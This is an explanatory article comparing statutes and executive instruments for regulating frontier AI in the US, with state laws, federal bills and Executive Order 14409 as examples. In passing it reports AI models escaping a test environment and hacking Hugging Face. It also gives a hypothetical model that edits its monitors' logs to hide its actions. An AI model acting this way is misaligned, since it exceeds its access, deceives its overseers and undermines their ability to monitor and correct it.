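# Statutes and executive instruments for regulating fast-moving AI development

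## Statutes, executive instruments and who may use them

AI regulation consists of the laws and official measures governments use to influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence systems. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Legislators often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, for instance more than 10^26 operations.

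A government can influence AI companies by passing a statute, a law made by a legislature, or by using an executive instrument, which is any measure the executive branch issues itself, from a formal regulation to a letter. It can also let the companies write their own rules and hope they follow them. The United States offers the most evidence on how these options compare, because since 2023 it has tried presidential orders, export-control letters, voluntary agreements and state legislation, often within months of one another.

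### How Congress makes a statute

A federal bill starts in either the House of Representatives or the Senate. According to the federal guide *How laws are made*, a committee researches and changes the bill, the full chamber votes on it, and the other chamber then follows much the same process. Both chambers must pass identical text, and they sometimes appoint a joint conference committee to produce it. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, calls successful overrides rare. Congress therefore usually has to accommodate the president's position while drafting the bill.

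The slow process of passing a statute gives it broad legal force. Congress can impose a new duty on private companies, such as reporting accidents, and punish violations with fines or prison terms. It can also create and fund an agency to enforce the duty. The law stays in place until Congress amends or repeals it or a court strikes it down.

Congress also controls the definitions on which other laws depend. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changed no statute and put no obligation on any company. Only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI, so the president could only ask an adviser to draft a new one for him within 60 days.

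### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. The practice goes back to George Washington, who asked his department heads for an account of their affairs. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though it is accepted that they have it. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report for Congress, that an order's legal effect must come either from the president's own constitutional powers, which matter mostly in military and foreign affairs, or from a power that Congress has delegated.

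The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which describes a sliding scale, than on the majority opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Congress has passed no law on building frontier models, so a president who tried to impose duties on developers purely on his own authority would be in the middle of that scale at best.

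Most AI orders give instructions only to officials. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary testing framework and expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

An order can reach companies when it draws on delegation, a legislature's grant of power to the executive to fill in or carry out a law. In the Defense Production Act, for example, Congress authorised the president to set priorities among contracts and to allocate materials and services for national defence. President Trump invoked the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. President Biden invoked it in October 2023 to require developers of AI models that posed serious security risks to notify the government during training and to share the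 results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the order could still go no further than powers Congress had already approved.

Biden's executive order on AI was easy to undo. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it (Koonin 2026, *Regulating AI Development*). Any president can rescind a predecessor's order. Congress can also cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power, or make it more secure by ratifying it in a later statute, as Richards notes.

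### Executive instruments in order of legal force

An agency's regulation can usually compel a private company to do more than a presidential order can, even though the president outranks every agency head.

An agency can write a rule only where Congress has given it rulemaking power. A valid rule binds everyone, including courts, to the same extent as a statute, according to an appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency normally publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it, takes public comments for at least 30 days, responds to them, publishes the final text and waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House budget office reviews significant rules. An agency may skip the comment stage for military or foreign affairs functions, or where the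 full process would be impracticable or against the public interest, so it can sometimes move quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Courts can throw out a rule that exceeds the statute behind it, and Congress can overturn one by a fast-track resolution or deny the agency money to enforce it.

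A directive or letter issued under an existing statute can bind its recipient as firmly as a rule would, but it binds nobody else. The best-known AI example comes from export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

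On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company replied that it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for all users. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the department ended the directive on 30 June.

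A letter like this has only the legal force that the statute it cites provides. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described treating a model as a controlled item and treating remote access to one as an export as both novel. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

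An executive order that uses no delegated power ranks third because it binds officials but not companies. Companies also cannot rely on it much, since such orders routinely include a clause, as the June 2026 order does, that prevents anyone from enforcing them against the government in court.

The weakest instrument in law is a negotiated agreement between officials and companies, which neither side can enforce. Six companies, for example, agreed to internal controls and outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since accepted target dates, the first being 31 December 2026.

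Companies may comply with government requests that have no legal force, though. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to Mayer Brown. No statute or order required this, but the developer had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight and probably did not consider the request optional.

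### Preemption and soft law

Companies in the United States are also subject to the laws of fifty states. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It happens automatically where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A federal law can act as a floor, which lets states be stricter, or as a ceiling, which does not. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a dispute over a proposed federal bill that would preempt state law for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The sponsor of a revised FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, is considering a floor that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues.

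A president cannot override state law with an order that rests on no statute. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but California's statute on frontier models still took effect the following month.

Soft law is the name for standards, frameworks and commitments that guide conduct but carry no legal penalties. For example, in October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They intended to update it as models changed, which they could do without legislation.

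Soft law can become enforceable over time. Arnold & Porter list several ways this could happen to the September accord. A regulator or private plaintiff could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it broke a public promise, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its commitment misled investors. Customers could write the same commitments into their contracts. Courts and insurers could come to treat the commitments as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. All of these routes depend on some other body of law, and it is hard to predict which of them a court would accept.

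### Where the line falls elsewhere

Not every country separates the legislature from the executive as sharply as the United States does. In the United Kingdom and most other parliamentary systems, ministers sit in the legislature, the government drafts most of the bills that pass, and its majority normally votes for them. A cabinet that wants binding rules for AI developers has less reason to stretch the meaning of an old statute, because it can usually get a new one passed. South Korea has a president, but its executive can introduce bills, and its AI statute leaves much of the detail to presidential decree.

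The European Union chose legislation while the United States took an executive-led approach, and CSIS regarded this contrast as perhaps the defining feature of Biden's 2023 order. But the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, use delegated acts to amend specified parts of the statute, including the computation threshold for the most capable models. These acts take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. A US agency can normally fill in a statute's details but cannot change its wording.

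Chinese ministries and regulators issue binding measures under broad existing laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies made the 2023 rules on generative AI services this way, without a vote in the National People's Congress. These measures most resemble American agency rules, though Chinese companies have far less chance of persuading a court to set them aside.

### Four yardsticks

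Four qualities matter when a government chooses among these instruments for a technology that changes within months. Speed is the time between the decision to act and the day companies have to comply. Expertise is whether the people who write and enforce a rule understand how the models work and can access them. Adaptability is how easily officials can revise a rule once changes in the technology have made it outdated. Legal authority is whether the body that acted had the power to do so, and therefore whether its rule would survive a lawsuit.

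An instrument that does well on one of these can do badly on another. The letter to Anthropic took effect at once, but within three weeks the government was in court over whether it had the power to send it. Adaptability can also make a measure less durable, since the next official can abandon it as quickly as the current one can revise it.

### The position in early December 2026

No federal statute governs the building of frontier models, and federal policy rests on presidential orders and the voluntary accord. Several states have passed their own laws. Tam's *United States* lists California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Democrats won both chambers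 of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which proposals could become law or whether a federal law should preempt the states. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump remains president and prefers light regulation, so any AI statute will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a check on heavy-handed bills.

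## The case for statutes

The first argument for regulating AI developers by statute is that voluntary commitments are not enough. When California's legislature passed SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, it acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, which set out what dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But the legislature also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A statute requires every developer to do what the more careful ones already do, and it lets the state fine those that don't comply. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, said the Illinois bill SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure", as quoted in Illinois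 Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

OpenAI now shares this view. Writing as the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover independent testing, cybersecurity, incident reports and common measures of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

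OpenAI had reasons beyond principle to ask for more regulation. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, although Lehane now lists it among the laws the company has supported. OpenAI's support weakens the claim that developers cannot operate under the rules, though it doesn't show that the rules are wise.

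Statutes also outlast the people who pass them. Steidler argued this for the Lexington Institute, a right-leaning think tank, in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*. He welcomed President Trump's order on voluntary testing of frontier models, but warned that without legislation other developers would eventually skirt the framework, and later orders would revoke it and might replace it with unreasonable restrictions. He wanted a bipartisan law that would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Trump's science adviser had agreed in July that its annual budget should rise from $20 million to $100 million. Steidler also thought the White House had a selfish reason to act, since voters would blame it for any AI disaster in the rest of Trump's term.

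A legislature also has to argue in public, by holding hearings, publishing the text and voting on the record. Under the June 2026 order, by contrast, officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models the testing framework covers, as Mondaq reports. This secrecy may be justified, since the benchmarks measure skill at cyberattacks, but an outsider cannot argue that a threshold is too high without knowing what it is. Lehane makes a similar complaint about frontier developers, which now largely set their own rules. He wants democratically accountable standards to replace this "fragmented system of private governance".

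The last argument for statutes is that they bind every company above their threshold from the same day, including those that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. OpenAI said that its tighter security after the July hack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A company that accepts such costs and delays alone gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

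These arguments have supporters in both parties. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Speaking to the Daily Herald, its Democratic House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, whose risks governments had addressed with safeguards. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan jointly drafted a federal AI law.

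People who favour statutes can still disagree about how strict they should be. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, also wants Congress to legislate, but mainly to protect experimentation. His statute would create regulatory sandboxes and legal safe harbours to let developers release new models sooner, and it would stop states from enforcing laws based on a tiny chance of existential disaster.

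### Who the state laws cover

Congress has enacted none of these ideas, so the working examples come from the states. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill that followed, SB 53, a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that her state's RAISE Act was not specific enough, and the legislature amended it to match California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois then used the same template and added audits.

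All three laws apply to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses name only large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored the rules.

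The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

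One objection to definitions like these is that legislators will freeze a mistaken view of the technology into law. Frazier criticises SB 53 and the RAISE Act for "rigid definitions and thresholds", which he expects to age badly, and notes that states legislated while admitting they didn't know how large the risks were. The computation threshold is the easiest to criticise. A developer may find a way to build a dangerous model with less computation, and California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day need a further law.

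Supporters can partly answer this objection by noting that the statutes leave most of the technical content to each company's framework, which the company must review every year. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions annually, starting by January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new state office write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. Still, California's recommendations take effect only if the legislature amends the law, so the 10^26 figure could stay in force well after people agree that it is wrong.

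Another objection is that newer developers may not be able to afford compliance. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra monitoring OpenAI wants in SB 53 would raise costs for these developers and could build a "moat" around the established ones, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. The $500 million revenue floor mostly deals with this for now, because it exempts start-ups from the expensive duties. The objection would be stronger if legislators lowered the floor or if a young company grew past it quickly.

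### Where the three laws differ

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, is the strictest of the three on most points.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
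| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

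Earlier drafts of the New York law required audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### One company under all three laws

Suppose a company called Pinecrest has $2 billion in revenue in 2027, trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations in 2028, and does business in all three states.

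Before Pinecrest develops the model in New York or Illinois, it must have a current disclosure statement on file in that state. The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts for officials. Pinecrest also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Operating without a current statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Pinecrest must also publish a safety framework on its website covering ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk when a model crosses one, when it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. None of the laws sets the thresholds. They require Pinecrest to follow its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it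 has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Pinecrest's staff will probably use the model for months before customers do, and a model can cause harm then too. The company therefore sends each state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Pinecrest must publish a transparency report by release day. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, Pinecrest must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. The company can put everything in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

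No official has to approve the release. These three laws would allow Pinecrest to release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, as long as it followed its framework and described the results honestly.

Two months later, engineers discover that the model has been hiding its actions during ordinary coding work by editing the logs its human monitors read. Nobody has been hurt. This is a critical safety incident if the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The first condition is easy to establish, but reasonable people at Pinecrest could disagree about the second, and the company makes the initial judgement.

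If Pinecrest concludes that the incident qualifies, it has 72 hours to tell the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services allows 15 days. Pinecrest would presumably write one report and send it to all of them within 72 hours. The report can be short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and, on the states' forms, whether it involved internal use. The public won't see it, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and release only anonymised, combined information.

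If a manager decides to say nothing, an engineer whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents can tell the attorney general in California or Illinois, and Pinecrest may not retaliate. Both laws also require a large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates. California's protection is stronger in court because, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Neither law's special protection covers an employee on an unrelated team who learns of the problem. That employee would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

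If all three attorneys general sued over the unreported incident and each won the maximum for a first violation, Pinecrest would pay $3 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company by itself, but the publicity of a lawsuit or the loss of customers who had relied on the company's statements might. People harmed by the model cannot sue under these laws, which leave enforcement to state officials.

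The Illinois auditor could also find the omission. Pinecrest must hire an independent auditor every year with no financial interest in the company, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether Pinecrest has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The audit checks paperwork and internal controls more than the model, so an auditor could honestly certify a company that had followed a weak framework.

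The laws have a gap. If the model had instead broken into another company's servers and copied confidential files, without injuring anyone or doing $1 billion of damage, Pinecrest might not have had to report it. The definition would cover the break-in only if the model had also deceived Pinecrest in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack was roughly this kind of incident. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Lehane wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models enter without permission.

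### The patchwork objection

Pinecrest has to deal with three sets of officials, and other states may add more. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and asked him to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state regulation had held back work on transistors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden raise the same concern in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, which describes the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork.

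The objection looks weak for these three laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical, and Pinecrest could comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. The laws also make room for federal action. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois has a similar provision, but it applies only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

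OpenAI has also changed its position here, and now encourages states to adopt the same safeguards so that Congress can later make them national law, a process it calls "reverse federalism". However, the next state does not have to copy the template, and a fourth law with a different threshold or definition of catastrophic risk would revive the objection.

Frazier also complains that a rule made in Sacramento affects 300 million people who had no vote on it, because developers usually build one model for the whole country. Harmonisation doesn't address this complaint, but a federal statute that preempted the state laws would.

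### The range of federal proposals

The mildest proposals would not require developers to do anything. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the federal standards institute publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that following them would be voluntary.

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is closer to the state laws. According to Mondaq, it would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo audits by government-designated organisations. It would also block state laws on model development for three years. Obernolte's separate FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model in an emergency.

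Other bills rely on lawsuits or technical controls. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would let victims sue when AI agents hack them, a right the three state laws do not give them. According to Crowell & Moring, House Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

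The most restrictive of these proposals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison. The bill would also have the United States seek international agreements to stop other countries from building such systems.

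The case for a ban is that a fine would come too late if a technology escaped human control, and that only a legislature can forbid private research outright. Lehane agrees that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but he wants common standards for deciding when to slow or stop. Sanders and Casar would stop advanced work first and let a regulator decide when it could resume.

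*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, such as the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If meeting one of these criteria were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already sell, given what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could legally train one that was superhuman at research and hacking, as long as it still shut down when someone tried to switch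 it off.

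## The case for executive instruments

Sanders and Casar had to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. People who prefer executive action expect legislators to keep having this problem with AI. They would leave most decisions to officials, who can examine the latest model, act within days or weeks, and change any instructions that turn out to be wrong.

### Energy in the executive

The argument is much older than AI. In *Federalist No. 70* (March 1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed constitution's choice of a single president over an executive council. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more readily from one person than from a group. He also thought a single president was easier to hold responsible, because the members of a council can blame one another for a bad decision.

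Hamilton did not want Congress to act as quickly as the president. He thought that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good most of the time, and that party quarrels make members deliberate and restrain the majority, even if they sometimes block useful plans. His essay therefore supports letting the president respond to an emergency, such as an AI model that can break into banks, but offers much less support for letting the president write permanent rules for an industry.

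The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that legislatures and courts in a modern state are always behind events, because they act slowly and know less than the executive. In a crisis, Congress usually hands over broad powers and reviews the results later. During the financial crisis of 2008, for example, Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to deal with troubled mortgage assets, and the Treasury soon spent much of it on shares in banks instead.

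Posner and Vermeule believe that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do. A president who wants the public's trust has to earn it, for instance by giving opponents a role or disclosing more than the law requires. These restraints are weak when the public can't see what officials are doing, which has been a problem with American AI policy in 2026. The 2008 example also depended on Congress granting money and powers, and Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models.

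### Threats or temporary rules

Another argument for executive action, besides speed, is that it can be informal. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in "Agency Threats" (2011) that officials facing a new industry may do better to use threats than binding rules. By a threat he meant a warning letter, speech, guidance document or private meeting in which an agency tells companies what it expects and hints at what it will do if they ignore it. Lawyers often criticise this as a way of avoiding proper procedure. Wu replied that the right method depends on the state of the industry. When a technology or business model is new, the agency doesn't know enough to write a good rule, and a bad one could constrain the industry for years. A threat can discourage the worst conduct in the meantime, and the agency can easily drop it if it was mistaken. Wu found threats much harder to justify once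 an industry has settled down.

Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, disagreed in "Regulating Disruptive Innovation" (2014). He had studied how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with software in medical devices. The agency issued a draft policy in the late 1980s, never finalized it, and relied on informal guidance for decades while software spread through hospitals. Cortez concluded that an agency that starts with threats finds it hard to move on from them, so a stopgap can become permanent. He preferred that an agency make a binding rule early, with an expiry date to limit the damage from any mistake.

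Wu and Cortez disagree less than it first seems. Both accept that regulators know little about a new technology and that a permanent rule written too early could do lasting harm. Cortez also accepts that threats are sometimes appropriate. They differ mainly over whether the agency will later make formal rules. Wu's approach works if officials watch the industry, learn from it and make those rules when they know enough. Cortez doubts that they will do this without a deadline. If officials neglected the subject completely, either approach would leave the industry without rules. But with an expiry date, companies would have had to comply until that date, and everyone would know when the next decision was due.

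Threats and temporary rules both require an agency that already has power over the industry. A threat works only if the company believes the agency could carry it out, and a temporary rule needs the same legal basis as a permanent one. No federal agency has general authority over frontier models. Officials who want to threaten an AI developer therefore need other leverage, such as export controls or government contracts.

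### How Executive Order 14409 works

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes President Trump's move away from a hands-off policy partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which turned out to be very good at finding flaws in existing software. Anthropic announced this in April 2026 and restricted access to the model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after cancelling the signing of an earlier version. The text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The most significant change from earlier drafts was a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

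The order's review process begins with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The NSA director consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

California, New York and Illinois use training computation to decide which developers their laws cover, so a company can usually work out for itself whether it is covered. The federal benchmark measures what a model can do. This is more sensible if the worry is cyberattacks, because a small model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify while a huge one without them might not. However, the developer needs the government to tell it whether its model qualifies.

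If Pinecrest, the fictional developer, chooses to take part, it can ask officials during development whether the model qualifies. If the NSA director decides that it does, Pinecrest can give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for its trade secrets and security. Pinecrest and the government then choose "trusted partners" together to receive the model early. These might be banks or power companies that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a model as capable.

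Under the White House order, the 30-day review comes before Pinecrest releases the model to its trusted partners, so the public might get the model much later. News reports often describe the process instead as a 30-day review before public release. The order leaves open what happens if Pinecrest has no trusted partners and plans to release the model to everyone at once. If officials found a serious problem on the last day, they would have no power under the order to stop the release and would have to persuade Pinecrest to wait.

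The order's clause against mandatory licensing gives developers less protection than they could easily have assumed. It covers only the section on frontier models, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. So the Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later did not contradict the order's wording, even if it was hard to reconcile with the order's spirit.

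The rest of the order deals mostly with defence against cyberattacks. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would share information about software flaws and coordinate fixes. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

A president can assign an agency a new task by signing an order, but only Congress can give it more money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out in a commentary on the White House text that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025.

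Trump issued a national security memorandum a few days after the order. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models quickly, but also to test them, and it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy, according to Klare. Companies that want to sell to the government have a strong reason to accept such terms, so purchasing is one of the executive's more effective tools.

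### What officials have done since June

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration withheld even the unclassified parts. An official explained that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cited Axios. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

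Officials presented it to companies at a private meeting on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten firms sent representatives, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. tportal reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three and Meta had yet to see the details. Both could be true if officials had revised the draft or shown the companies only part of it. Semafor also noted that an uninvited developer might have to decide whether to join a programme without having read its terms.

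According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials also told the companies at the meeting that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption leaves out many of the strongest Chinese systems. A voluntary programme would have had trouble recruiting Chinese developers anyway, but American officials can download and test an open model after release without the developer's permission.

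It is harder to establish which companies have taken part, because attending a briefing does not commit a company to submit a model. The clearest evidence of cooperation predates the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. The order may have made these arrangements more regular, but it did not start them.

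The best-known example of trusted partners in practice also came before the framework was finished. In late June, OpenAI held back its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and officials reportedly approved access one customer at a time. Approving each customer gives officials considerably more control than the order suggests when it describes choosing partners as a collaboration.

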